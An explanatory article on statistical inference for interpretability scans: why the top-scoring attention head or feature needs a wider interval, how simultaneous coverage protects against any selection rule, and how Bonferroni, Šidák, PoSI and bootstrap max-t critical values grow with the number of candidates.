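# Confidence intervals that cover every neuron, head or feature at once, compared with intervals conditional on selection

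## Why the best-scoring component needs a wider interval

A 95% confidence interval is a range around an estimate, calculated by a procedure that captures the true value in 95 of every 100 repetitions of a study. This guarantee applies to a quantity that the researcher chose before seeing the data. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks often choose afterwards, by measuring hundreds or millions of parts and reporting the one with the highest score. The usual interval is too narrow for that part, and in bad cases it almost never contains the true value. Statisticians correct this either by widening the intervals until they hold for every part at once, or by recalculating the interval conditional on that part having scored highest.

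### Components and their scores

Mechanistic interpretability explains a network's behaviour by its internal representations and computations. Early work examined neurons, the single units of a network. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), researchers moved on because what a network represents need not correspond to individual neurons. Many now study attention heads, the units of a language model that carry information from one position in a text to another. Others train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. Neurons, heads, whole layers and features are all components, parts of a network that a researcher can score one at a time.

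The number of components ranges from hundreds to millions. GPT-2 small, an early language model that researchers still use as a test bed, has 144 heads. Mistral-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024, and Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, scored all of them and 65 other locations. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* splits Gemma models into millions of features, and *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) supplies autoencoders for every layer and sublayer of five models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

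To score a component, a researcher usually interferes with it and measures what changes. Ablation replaces the component's output with zero or with its average output, and *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) notes that a full scan takes one evaluation per head. Activation patching, as *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) describes it, swaps in the activation that the network produced on a corrupted version of the input. For example, in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) gave GPT-2 small four common words, followed by the first three again, and the model had to predict the fourth. Huang ablated each of the 144 heads in turn and scored it by the average drop in the log-probability of the correct word.

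Suppose a researcher does the same with a model of 1,024 heads and n = 100 prompts. Write $D_j(x)$ for the drop on prompt $x$ when head $j$ is missing. The estimate for head $j$ is the average over the prompts, and its true value is the average over the whole population of prompts from which those 100 came:

$$\hat\theta_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_j(x_i), \qquad \theta_j = \mathbb{E}[D_j(x)].$$

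The standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true mean, is the standard deviation of $D_j$ across prompts divided by $\sqrt{n}$. If a head's drops have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats (the unit of log-probability under natural logarithms), 100 prompts give a standard error of 0.05 nats. The ordinary 95% interval then extends 1.96 standard errors, about 0.1 nats, on each side of the estimate. The multiplier 1.96 is called the critical value.

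Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, attribute sampling error to the choice of prompts. A claim about how a model handles a task concerns all the prompts of that kind, but the researcher has seen only a few of them. For any one prompt and intervention, the effect is exact, because a network with fixed weights gives the same output every time. They computed exact scores for the connections between components of GPT-2 small and found standard deviations across prompts close to half the mean. With a standard deviation of half the mean, averaging over 100 prompts would reduce the standard error to 5% of the mean. A popular gradient-based approximation was much noisier, with standard deviations that often exceeded the mean. One consequence is that a new batch of prompts from the same source yields a different set of important components,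 which Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) call resampling variance in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*.

### The winner's curse

Now let none of the 1,024 heads have any effect, so that every true value is zero. Each estimate still misses zero by a random amount. Divided by its standard error, it behaves like a draw from the standard normal distribution, and the top-ranked head is the largest of 1,024 such draws. For $m$ independent draws the expected maximum lies a little below $\sqrt{2\log m}$. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper in probability theory, gives the correction:

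$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{j\le m} Z_j\Big] \approx \sqrt{2\log m} - \frac{\log\log m + \log 4\pi - 2\gamma}{\sqrt{8\log m}}, \qquad \gamma \approx 0.577.$$

With $m$ = 1,024, the first term is 3.72 and the correction is 0.44, so the expected top score is about 3.3 standard errors. The researcher would therefore expect to report a head with a score of about 0.16 nats and an interval from 0.07 to 0.26, which looks like a clear effect even though the head's true effect is zero. For a million features, the same formula gives about 4.9 standard errors.

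An ordinary 95% interval around the best-scoring component contains zero only if the largest draw is below 1.96. A single draw is below 1.96 with probability 0.975, so all $m$ are with probability $0.975^m$. That is 78% for ten components, under 3% for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, and less than one in a hundred billion for 1,024 heads.

Real heads all run on the same prompts, so their errors are correlated and these exact probabilities no longer apply. Correlation can reduce the problem, since heads whose errors move together give fewer independent chances of a lucky score. Under any pattern of dependence, the expected maximum of $m$ normal errors is at most $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard errors.

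About 973 of the 1,024 intervals contain zero, so the batch as a whole has the promised 95% coverage. The 51 or so that miss all belong to the heads with the most extreme estimates, roughly half at the top of the ranking and half at the bottom. *Rank conditional coverage and confidence intervals in high dimensional problems* (2017) describes this as a general pattern, in which ordinary intervals reach their average coverage by covering parameters with unremarkable estimates too often and those with extreme estimates too rarely. A researcher who reports only the top-ranked heads is therefore reporting the intervals that are more likely to miss.

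Statisticians call this upward bias in the winning estimate the winner's curse. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, add that it is worst when many candidates compete closely for first place. If one component is far better than the rest, it wins in nearly every sample, so chance has little effect on the selection. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated ordinary 90% intervals for the winner. The intervals contained the true value in 0.85% of datasets when no candidate had any effect, in 77.9% when the signal was moderate, and in 88.8% when it was strong.

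Real scans can fall at either end of that range. Huang scored GPT-2's heads on two separate halves of the prompts and found nearly the same ranking both times, with a rank correlation of 0.974. Luck evidently played a small part in the overall ranking, but a correlation over all 144 heads does not show how close the top scores were. At the other extreme, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a search through an untrained language model with random weights. The search compared internal directions in each layer with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences, and several correlations passed the usual 5% threshold. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs of people because the analysis did not correct for the number of brain locations it tested.

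According to the same paper, a correction for multiple comparisons would remove those correlations but not other false findings in interpretability, which are large relative to chance but no larger than a random network would give. A wider interval also cannot correct a score that measures the wrong thing. Huang found that one natural way of programming the ablation interferes with a mixture of all the heads, and its scores were almost uncorrelated with the correct ones. Wider intervals deal only with sampling error and selection, but the need for them there is clear enough that *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, calls on statisticians to develop multiple-testing methods for researchers who screen thousands of neurons.

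### What an interval can promise

Whether an interval for the winner is valid depends on which repetitions of the study one counts. Let $C_j$ be the interval for head $j$, and let $\hat J$ be the head that the researcher ends up reporting. The hat indicates that this head depends on the data, so another 100 prompts might produce a different one. The selection rule is the procedure, formal or informal, that leads from the data to $\hat J$. The candidate family is the full list of components and scores that the researcher could have reported. Goeman and Solari (2022), in *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference*, stress that this list includes everything that would have been selected had the data been different, and that it may be unknown when an analyst chooses freely. In the running example, the family is the 1,024 heads.

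Marginal coverage is the textbook guarantee. For any one head named in advance, say head 7 of layer 12, the interval contains the true value in 95% of repetitions:

$$P(\theta_j \in C_j) \ge 0.95 \quad \text{for each fixed } j.$$

Simultaneous coverage asks for all 1,024 intervals to be right together. A repetition in which even one of them fails counts as a failure:

$$P(\theta_j \in C_j \text{ for all } j = 1,\dots,m) \ge 0.95.$$

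Unconditional selective coverage looks only at the reported head, whichever that is each time. The researcher draws new prompts, picks a new winner, and checks the winner's interval:

$$P(\theta_{\hat J} \in C_{\hat J}) \ge 0.95.$$

Conditional coverage sorts the repetitions by winner and makes the same demand within every pile. Among the datasets in which head 7 of layer 12 wins, its interval must be right 95% of the time, and likewise for every other head that could win:

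$$P(\theta_j \in C_j \mid \hat J = j) \ge 0.95 \quad \text{for each } j.$$

Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014), in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, argue for this last standard on the principle that an answer "must be valid, given that the question was asked". In their example, scientists measure many quantities and test only those whose estimates lie more than one standard error from zero. An ordinary 5% test then rejects about 16% of the true null hypotheses they test. Over all repetitions of the study, each true null hypothesis is still rejected only 5% of the time, because in most repetitions it isn't tested.

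Simultaneous coverage implies unconditional selective coverage, since the winner's interval cannot fail while all the intervals hold. Conditional coverage implies it too, because the overall rate is an average of the rates in the separate piles, weighted by how often each head wins:

$$P(\theta_{\hat J} \in C_{\hat J}) = \sum_{j} P(\theta_j \in C_j \mid \hat J = j)\,P(\hat J = j) \ge 0.95.$$

Simultaneous coverage does not imply conditional coverage, which is less obvious. Neufeld and colleagues show the gap with one candidate whose true effect is four standard errors and a field of others with no effect at all. They built 90% intervals in the ordinary way and also with the Bonferroni correction, which secures simultaneous coverage by dividing the permitted error equally among the candidates. Over 2,000 simulated datasets the winner's interval contained its true value at these rates:

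| Datasets counted | Bonferroni interval | Ordinary interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 98.3% | 85.2% |
| The real effect wins | 100% | 93.6% |
| A candidate with no effect wins | 81.1% | 0% |

The figures imply that a null candidate won about 9% of the time. A null candidate can win only when chance puts its estimate far from zero, and in those cases even the widened interval often excludes zero. These misses are rare enough that overall coverage is still 98.3%. Neufeld and colleagues regard them as a serious defect, because an analyst who has picked the wrong candidate is then also more likely to be wrong about its effect. They grant that others may reasonably prefer the unconditional standard, and that requiring conditional coverage can leave almost no power to detect anything.

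Conditional coverage does not imply simultaneous coverage either, because it applies only to the interval for the reported head and not to those for the other 1,023. Fithian and colleagues therefore describe their criterion as neither weaker nor stronger than control over the whole family.

Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, base the choice between conditional and unconditional guarantees on the question being asked. Someone who picked out drug A because it won a trial, and wants to know how well drug A works, needs a conditional guarantee. An unconditional one may be enough for someone asking about the winning treatment, whichever it is. The same distinction applies to heads. "Head 7 of layer 12 has an effect of this size" is a claim about one named component, while "the best head found by this scan has an effect of this size"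 is a claim about whichever head the scan selects.

Much of the literature uses tests instead of intervals, with two error rates. The family-wise error rate is the probability of rejecting at least one true null hypothesis in the family. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false rejections among all rejections, $\mathbb{E}[V/\max(R,1)]$ when $V$ of $R$ rejections are false, so controlling it still allows some false rejections in a long list.

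For intervals, simultaneous coverage corresponds to family-wise error control, and the false coverage rate corresponds to the false discovery rate. The false coverage rate is the expected share of reported intervals that miss their true values. When only one component is reported, it equals one minus the unconditional selective coverage. When fifty are reported, it is an average over the list, and *Rank conditional coverage* warns that controlling this average still leaves the top-ranked entries covered too rarely and the middle-ranked ones too often.

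### Two routes to a valid interval

Neufeld and colleagues identify two common ways to achieve unconditional selective coverage, both of which avoid the difficulty that the target itself is random. In the first, the researcher raises the critical value until the intervals for all $m$ candidates cover their targets simultaneously at the desired rate, then reports the interval for whichever component was selected. The family of candidates is fixed in advance, so validity does not depend on the selection rule. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (Perry, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls corrections of this kind "infer-and-widen". They keep the interval centred on the inflated estimate and widen it equally on both sides to compensate.

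The second approach conditions on the selection. The researcher works out how the winning estimate would be distributed across only those datasets in which the same component wins, and builds the interval from that distribution. This requires knowing the selection rule well enough to identify those datasets. Splitting the data avoids this requirement. Huang picked the top five heads on one half of the prompts and measured their effects on the other half, where an ordinary interval is valid because Huang did not use those prompts to choose the heads. Fithian and colleagues instead use all the data for both steps and discard only the information that the component was selected.

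## Proof that covering every candidate protects against any selection rule

The interval for a reported component can miss its true value only if some interval in the family misses, so simultaneous coverage protects researchers however they chose the component. Conversely, if researchers may use any selection rule, no set of intervals with less than simultaneous coverage gives the same protection.

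### The argument in both directions

Let $\hat J$ be the head that the researcher reports, by whatever route. Then

$$\{\theta_{\hat J} \notin C_{\hat J}\} \subseteq \bigcup_{j=1}^{m} \{\theta_j \notin C_j\}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P(\theta_{\hat J} \notin C_{\hat J}) \le P(\text{some interval misses}) \le 0.05.$$

The inclusion holds in every dataset because $\hat J$ is always one of the $m$ candidates. It does not depend on how the choice relates to the data, on the shape of the distribution, or on the correlation between the heads' errors. The distribution and the correlation matter earlier, when the researcher builds the intervals and has to show that they cover all the true values simultaneously with the stated probability.

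*Post-Selection Inference for Network Structure* (2026) extends the argument to selection that uses any information from outside the scan, so a researcher may study attention patterns, read another group's results or toss a coin before picking a head. A researcher who reports ten heads has the same protection, since all ten intervals contain their true values whenever all 1,024 do.

For the converse, suppose that the 1,024 intervals hold together in only 80% of repetitions. In the other 20%, at least one of them misses. An adversary who knew the true values could report a head with a missed interval whenever there was one, and any head otherwise:

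$$\hat J_{\text{adv}} \in \arg\min_{j} \mathbf{1}\{\theta_j \in C_j\}, \qquad P(\theta_{\hat J_{\text{adv}}} \in C_{\hat J_{\text{adv}}}) = P(\theta_j \in C_j \text{ for all } j) = 0.80.$$

The adversary's reported interval contains its true value with the same probability that all the intervals in the family contain theirs. A coverage guarantee that holds for every selection rule must hold for the adversary's rule, where it is equivalent to simultaneous coverage.

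Kuchibhotla, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression*, state both directions as one theorem. A set of confidence regions has coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ after every data-dependent selection if and only if it has simultaneous coverage of at least $1-\alpha$. They remark that the proof uses only set theory and nothing specific to regression, so it applies equally to heads or features. Jaman, Ertefaie and colleagues (2025), in *Valid post-selection inference for penalized G-estimation*, restate the theorem for finding patient characteristics that change the effect of a treatment. Bontemps, Bachoc and Neuvial (2025), in *Inference post region selection*, use the same adversary for a researcher who selects a stretch of a genome or an area of a brain image and estimates its average signal.

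The equivalence requires coverage under every rule. For one fixed rule, narrower intervals may be enough. For example, a researcher who always reports head 7 of layer 12 needs only the ordinary interval. Leeb, Pötscher and Ewald (2015), in *On Various Confidence Intervals Post-Model-Selection*, define the smallest critical value valid for a given rule. This value is never larger than the universal one, but it depends on the rule and can be cumbersome to compute.

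Bontemps and colleagues also explain why correcting for only part of a search is not enough. Even if the intervals within each candidate model simultaneously cover their targets at the stated rate, those in the selected model may not, because the selection may favour models in which an interval has missed. In a network, a researcher makes this mistake by choosing the most interesting layer from the results and then correcting only for the 32 heads in it. Suppose that the intervals within any one layer all cover their targets simultaneously 95% of the time, and that errors are independent between layers. There is then no miss in any of the 32 layers in $0.95^{32}$, or 19%, of repetitions. A rule that chose a layer with a miss whenever there was one would therefore reduce simultaneous coverage in the selected layer to 19%.

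### Post-selection inference in regression

The theorem grew out of PoSI, a method for linear regression introduced in *Valid Post-Selection Inference* (Berk, Brown and colleagues, 2013). A regression predicts a response as a weighted sum of predictors. Analysts commonly use the data to decide which predictors to keep, then report ordinary intervals for the coefficients of those that remain. PoSI makes these intervals valid by covering every coefficient that the analyst could have reported.

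To count those coefficients, we have to decide what a coefficient means. Berk and colleagues give the example of predicting who will buy a high-tech gadget. In a regression on age alone, younger people might be less likely to buy. With income included, younger people might be more likely to buy than older people on the same income. Both age coefficients can be correct despite their opposite signs because, as Berk and colleagues put it, "a difference in adjustment implies a difference in parameters".

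Each predictor therefore has a separate coefficient in every submodel that contains it. With $p$ predictors, a submodel containing a given predictor can include or omit each of the other $p-1$, so there are $2^{p-1}$ such submodels for each predictor and $p\,2^{p-1}$ coefficients in all. Ten predictors give 1,023 submodels and 5,120 coefficients. Kuchibhotla and colleagues observe that an analyst with ten predictors and 500 observations has about ten times as many coefficients as observations.

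Let $\mu$ be the vector of expected responses and $X_M$ the matrix of the predictors in submodel $M$. The targets in that submodel are

$$\beta_M = \arg\min_{b}\lVert \mu - X_M b\rVert^2 = (X_M^\top X_M)^{-1}X_M^\top \mu .$$

This is the best linear approximation to $\mu$ that the predictors in $M$ allow. It exists, and the least-squares estimate is unbiased for it, even if $\mu$ is not a linear function of those predictors. The guarantee therefore holds even when every candidate model is wrong, including the full one.

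The PoSI constant $K$ is the smallest number for which

$$P\Big(\max_{M}\max_{j\in M}\frac{|\hat\beta_{j\cdot M}-\beta_{j\cdot M}|}{\mathrm{SE}_{j\cdot M}}\le K\Big)\ge 1-\alpha ,$$

where $\beta_{j\cdot M}$ is the coefficient of predictor $j$ in submodel $M$. The analyst uses $K$ in place of 1.96. Its value depends on the predictors, the list of submodels and the desired coverage, and it grows with $p$ at a rate set by the correlations among the predictors. It does not depend on the selection rule. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the intervals for all the coefficients in the selected submodel hold together.

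The guarantee covers the coefficient in the selected submodel, which may differ from the coefficient in the full model. Leeb and colleagues simulated how often PoSI intervals cover the full-model coefficient, and the lowest coverage they found ranged from 5% to 91%, depending on the selection method and the predictors. At least one of the three researchers also doubts the merits of targeting a coefficient whose meaning changes with the data.

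Berk and colleagues distinguish three kinds of selection: formal, by running an algorithm; informal, by looking at diagnostic plots; and after the fact, for example by deciding that a predictor helps too little to justify the cost of collecting it. PoSI covers all three because each results in one submodel from the list for any given dataset. The analyst's behaviour is then a function from datasets to submodels, and the theorem holds for every such function, even if nobody could write it down. Analysts need not say what they would have done with other data. They may change their minds and, as Kuchibhotla and colleagues add, restart the selection as often as they like.

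The original method requires normally distributed errors of equal variance. *Uniformly valid confidence intervals post-model-selection* (Bachoc, Preinerstorfer and Steinberger, 2016) extended it to large samples with non-normal errors, unequal variances or yes-or-no responses. Scans of networks depend on large-sample results like these because the drops caused by ablation may not be normally distributed, and some heads' drops vary much more across prompts than others'.

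### Single components and circuits

A scan that ablates $m$ heads one at a time has a family of $m$ targets, one per head. Each target is the effect of ablating that head while the rest of the network is intact. Correlation between the heads' estimation errors changes the critical value but not the number of targets.

The family grows as it does in regression once the researcher also ablates other heads. Let $L(S)$ be the expected log-probability of the correct word when every head in the set $S$ is missing. The effect of head $j$ when $S$ is already missing is

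$$\theta_{j\mid S} = L(S) - L(S\cup\{j\}).$$

The single-head scan estimates $\theta_{j\mid\emptyset}$, the effect of removing head $j$ with nothing else removed. Suppose two heads can each supply the correct word on their own. Removing the second head then has almost no effect in the intact network, but it destroys the prediction after the first has been removed. Both figures are correct, as in the example of age and income.

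Since $S$ can be any subset of the other $m-1$ heads, there are $m\,2^{m-1}$ such effects, or about $1.6\times10^{45}$ for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Many researchers study circuits, which are sets of components that together carry out a task. Removing a circuit $S$ has the effect $L(\emptyset)-L(S)$, and GPT-2 small has $2^{144}-1$ possible circuits of heads, or about $2.2\times10^{43}$.

If the heads' effects added up, $\theta_{j\mid S}$ would be the same for every $S$, and the family would shrink back to $m$ members. Similarly, Berk and colleagues note that in regression, a predictor orthogonal to all the others has the same coefficient in every submodel. A researcher can't assume that effects add up in a network, as the two heads that can replace each other show.

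A more practical way to keep the family small is to restrict it in advance. Berk and colleagues let the analyst limit the list to submodels of a certain size, provided that the analyst sets the limit without using the response. In a model with 1,024 heads, a researcher who allows circuits of one or two heads has 524,800 candidates. Allowing three adds another 178 million. Berk and colleagues also consider an analyst who is interested in one predictor from the start and uses the data only to choose which others to include with it. That leaves $2^{p-1}$ targets, one for each submodel containing the predictor. The equivalent for heads is a researcher who picks one head in advance and then looks for a set of other ablations that makes its effect apparent.

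If a researcher scans single heads, combines the strongest into a circuit and reports the circuit's effect on the same prompts, simultaneous intervals for the 1,024 single-head effects do not cover the circuit's effect. *ObserverBench* (2026) avoids this problem by using new prompts. It ranked 784 heads by how strongly they attended to the relevant value in the text, then ablated only the top 32, one at a time, on a separate set of prompts. From the results it selected eight heads, at most two per layer. Ignoring the limit per layer, there are 10.5 million ways to choose eight heads from 32. The paper then compared the eight with matched control heads on another 256 prompts. Those prompts had played no part in the selection, so an ordinary interval was valid for that comparison.

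### What the researcher must fix in advance

The theorem holds for any choice from the list of candidates, provided the researcher does not extend the list after seeing the data. Kuchibhotla and colleagues give the example of an analyst who starts with $p$ predictors and, after looking at the data, decides to try products of pairs of them as well. Their guarantee does not cover those products. In a network, the researcher extends the list by switching to a new metric, a different set of prompts, a layer left out of the original scan or another dictionary of features.

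Suppose a researcher scores 1,024 heads by the drop in log-probability, finds nothing striking, and tries four more metrics, such as accuracy or the margin over the second-best word. The researcher then reports the largest standardised effect across all five metrics. Each candidate is now one head under one metric, so the family has 5 × 1,024 = 5,120 members.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing causal claims about networks, offers the Bonferroni correction as a simple option for a researcher who scans many components or circuits and reports the best. With 5,120 candidates, the correction allows each interval a 0.05/5,120 chance of missing the true value, or 1 in 102,400. A single metric would leave 1,024 candidates and allow a chance of 1 in 20,480. For normal errors, the critical value is 4.42 with all 5,120 candidates, up from 4.06 with a single metric. If the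 standard error is 0.05 nats, the interval for a drop in log-probability extends 0.22 nats on each side of the estimate, compared with 0.20 for a single metric.

If the researcher tries all five metrics but corrects only for the 1,024 heads, the probability that some interval misses its true value can be as high as 5 × 5% = 25%, so the guaranteed coverage falls from 95% to 75%. The actual loss of coverage is probably smaller, because the five metrics use the same outputs and their errors are likely to be correlated. But the researcher would have to estimate those correlations to claim more than 75%.

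Counting five metrics is correct only if the researcher would have stopped at five whatever the results. If disappointing results on those five would have led the researcher to try a sixth, the sixth belongs in the family even though nobody computed it. A researcher who cannot say where the search would have ended has no value of $m$ to correct for and needs new prompts. Four extra metrics widen the interval by only 9%, so a researcher loses little precision by listing every metric that might be useful before the scan begins.

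Shortening the list of candidates is safe if the decision doesn't depend on the scores. In regression with fixed predictors, Berk and colleagues allow an analyst to discard candidates based on correlations among the predictors, without looking at the response. Similarly, a researcher can leave out heads based on the network's architecture or results on other prompts.

The standard errors must also be valid, because the theorem assumes simultaneous coverage. Suppose the 100 prompts come from ten templates, with ten prompts each, and a head's drops on prompts from the same template have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the average is then 5.5 times what it would be if the prompts were independent, so a researcher who assumes independence must multiply the calculated standard error by 2.3 to get the true one. Without that correction, an interval with a critical value of 4.06 extends only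 1.73 true standard errors on each side, which makes it narrower than a correct interval with no allowance for selection.

A small sample causes a milder problem. If the drops are normal and the researcher estimates each head's standard deviation from the same 100 prompts, the critical value for 1,024 heads should be about 4.25 instead of 4.06. PoSI requires an estimate of the error variance that is independent of the coefficient estimates. Leeb and colleagues object that such an estimate is possible only in special cases unless some overall linear model is correct. Bachoc and colleagues avoid this problem by using variance estimates that tend to be too high, which make the intervals wider than necessary but preserve their coverage.

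If a researcher trains a sparse autoencoder on the evaluation prompts, the list of true values is no longer fixed, so simultaneous coverage over the list has no clear meaning. Another sample of prompts would produce a different dictionary, and feature 512 in one need not resemble feature 512 in the other. Correcting for the number of features in the finished dictionary does not solve this, because training has already used the same data to search a continuous range of directions.

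Using a dictionary trained on other text, such as the published autoencoders of *Gemma Scope 2*, can avoid the problem. The features are fixed after training, so intervals computed from a fresh, independent sample of evaluation prompts can cover all of them at once with 95% probability. The researcher may then use any information, including the evaluation prompts, to choose among the features.

### When the selection rule is not adversarial

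No researcher knows the true values, so nobody can follow the adversary's rule exactly. One can object that universal intervals are wide because they guard against someone who does not exist. Leeb and colleagues provide evidence for this view. They simulated regressions with 30 observations and ten predictors, using three different sets of predictors, and searched for the true coefficients that gave the lowest coverage. They selected the submodels with AIC and BIC, which balance a model's fit against its size, and with the lasso, which shrinks some coefficients to exactly zero. The lowest coverage of nominal 95% intervals varied across the three sets of predictors as follows:

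| Selection method | Ordinary interval | PoSI interval |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | 81–92% | 99–100% |
| BIC | 84–89% | 99–100% |
| Lasso | 93–95% | 100% |

The ordinary intervals fell moderately short of their nominal coverage, and the PoSI intervals were wider than these methods required. However, Leeb and colleagues kept the predictor of interest in every submodel, so the data determined only which other predictors accompanied it. A scan selects the component itself because its estimate is large, so its interval is subject to the full winner's curse. The simulations are therefore reassuring about a head the researcher named in advance, but not about the winner of a scan.

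A researcher who reports the most significant candidate can also come close to the adversary's choice without knowing any true values. Berk and colleagues describe a "significance hunting" rule, which selects the submodel containing the most significant coefficient. When every true effect is zero, an interval misses the true value exactly when its estimate lies more than $K$ standard errors from zero. If any candidate's interval misses, the most significant candidate's does too, so this rule needs the full PoSI correction. Leeb and colleagues consider the rule hard to justify in regression, where analysts usually want a model that fits well. In a scan of heads, however, it is natural to report the largest standardised effect.

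Even then, the correction is often larger than necessary. If no head has an effect and a researcher reports only the largest positive drop, the interval can miss only by lying entirely above zero, which happens in about 2.5% of repetitions instead of 5%. If one head's effect is so strong that the head is always selected, its interval with a critical value of 4.06 covers the true effect 99.995% of the time.

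The extra width can hide real effects. Jaman and colleagues tested a universal method on simulated data from 500 patients with 20 to 100 candidate covariates. Its intervals excluded zero for at most 8% of the real effects in the selected model, while another method that also kept its error rate below 5% detected nearly all of them. They attribute the poor result to a term in their formula that grows with the number of covariates, so other simultaneous methods may perform better.

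Defenders of universal intervals reply that the real selection rule is often unknown. Berk and colleagues suspect that applied researchers look at their data more than they report in published articles. Bachoc and colleagues add that many selection procedures are almost impossible to formalise, and that some researchers choose the models that let them reject many hypotheses. A method that conditions on the selection, such as *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso* (2013), needs the rule stated exactly. Kuchibhotla and colleagues doubt that analysts will keep to one formal method when its results disappoint them. They concede that their own approach ignores the rule even when the analyst followed a single one, and that it gives no conditional guarantee.

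The reply is especially strong when someone else has to rely on the result. Méloux and colleagues point out that people increasingly propose interpretability methods for safety audits and regulatory compliance. An auditor can check a list of heads, metrics and prompts against a plan written before the scan, but can't check what the researcher would have reported if the results had been different.

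Splitting the data also gives valid intervals when the selection rule is unknown. Kuchibhotla and colleagues object that it leaves fewer observations for each step, and that an analyst may try several splits and report the most favourable one. Both objections are weaker when new prompts are easy to produce, as they were for Huang's lists of common words. Simultaneous intervals are more useful when prompts are scarce, or when the researcher has already looked at all of them.

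## How the width grows with the number of candidates

Intervals that cover a million components at once are about 2.8 times as wide as ordinary ones, and intervals that cover ten million are about three times as wide. The width grows slowly because large normal errors are so rare that a slightly higher critical value is enough to cover many more candidates. These figures apply when the researcher fixes the list of components in advance and their average scores have nearly normal errors. Intervals that cover every direction in a layer must be much wider, and the normal approximation can fail completely for features that are active on only a few prompts.

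### Critical values for a list of components

Suppose that each of $m$ intervals misses its true value with probability $a$. The probability that at least one misses is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, $ma$, however the errors are correlated. The Bonferroni correction sets $a = \alpha/m$, which keeps the total at or below $\alpha$. Half of $a$ goes to each tail of the normal distribution, so the critical value is

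$$c_{\text{Bonferroni}} = \Phi^{-1}\Big(1-\frac{\alpha}{2m}\Big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function.

If the errors are independent, the probability that all $m$ intervals hold is exactly $(1-a)^m$. The Šidák correction sets this equal to $1-\alpha$ and solves for $a$:

$$a = 1-(1-\alpha)^{1/m}, \qquad c_{\text{Šidák}} = \Phi^{-1}\Big(\tfrac12+\tfrac12(1-\alpha)^{1/m}\Big).$$

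At 95% joint coverage, each interval may miss about 2.6% more often under the Šidák correction than under Bonferroni, which narrows it by less than 0.2%. Zbyněk Šidák proved in 1967 that correlation between normal errors never lowers the joint coverage of such intervals below its value for independent errors, so the correction is also valid for heads that share prompts.

The table gives both critical values at 95%. The last two columns use the running example, in which 100 prompts give a standard error of 0.05 nats.

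| Candidates | Bonferroni | Šidák | Half-width with 100 prompts (nats) | Prompts needed for a half-width of 0.098 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 0.098 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 4.06 | 4.05 | 0.203 | 428 |
| 100,000 | 5.03 | 5.02 | 0.251 | 658 |
| 1 million | 5.45 | 5.45 | 0.273 | 774 |
| 10 million | 5.85 | 5.84 | 0.292 | 890 |

A simple bound on the normal tail explains the slow growth. A standard normal error exceeds $c$ in absolute value with probability at most $e^{-c^2/2}$. Setting $m\,e^{-c^2/2}$ equal to $\alpha$ gives

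$$c = \sqrt{2\log(m/\alpha)}.$$

For a million candidates this comes to 5.80, about 6% above the exact value. Because $m$ appears inside both a logarithm and a square root, even a large mistake in counting candidates has little effect on the width. Going from one million to two million adds 0.12 standard errors, or about 2% of the width. A researcher who is unsure how many candidates the search could have included can therefore round up without widening the interval much.

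The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so the number needed to offset the correction is proportional to $c^2$. With a million candidates, matching the width of one uncorrected interval takes $(5.45/1.96)^2$, or 7.7, times as many prompts. In the running example, each further tenfold increase in candidates adds about 116 prompts. Keeping an 80% chance that the interval excludes zero takes only about five times as many prompts with a million candidates as with one, because the true effect must be 6.29 standard errors instead of 2.80. By comparison, splitting the prompts in half widens an ordinary interval by a factor of 1.41.

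These figures apply when the standard errors are known. With 100 prompts and normally distributed drops, estimating each standard deviation from the same prompts raises the critical value for a million candidates from the table's 5.45 to about 5.90.

### Taking the correlation between components into account

The Bonferroni and Šidák corrections use only the number of candidates, so they are larger than necessary when the heads' errors move together. The max-t correction instead takes the critical value from the distribution of the largest standardised error, with the correlations estimated from the data. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *Locally Simultaneous Inference*, describe this as the typical approach for normal observations. For the scan of heads, it works as follows:

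1. For each head $j$, compute the mean $\hat\theta_j$ and standard deviation $s_j$ of its drops over the $n$ prompts.
2. Turn every drop into a standardised residual, $r_{ij} = (D_j(x_i)-\hat\theta_j)/s_j$.
3. Draw a random weight $w_i$ from the standard normal distribution for each prompt. Using the same weights for every head, compute $T^*_j = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_i w_i r_{ij}$.
4. Record the largest $|T^*_j|$ across all the heads.
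5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 thousands of times, and let $c$ be the 95th percentile of the recorded maxima.
6. Report $\hat\theta_j \pm c\,s_j/\sqrt n$ for whichever heads are of interest.

Steps 3 to 5 are the multiplier bootstrap. Step 2 subtracts each head's mean effect, leaving only its variation across prompts. The same weight multiplies every head's residual on a given prompt, so heads that vary together across prompts also vary together in the simulated errors.

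The procedure needs no further runs of the network. For a million features and 1,000 prompts, the scores fill a table of a billion entries, or 4 gigabytes at four bytes each. A thousand draws need about a trillion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor completes in seconds. The full correlation matrix would have a trillion entries, but the bootstrap never computes it. Measuring the scores takes far more computation, since ablating each feature separately on each prompt requires a billion runs. With only a thousand draws, the critical value is slightly random, which alone gives the coverage a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. Ten thousand draws reduce this to 0.2.

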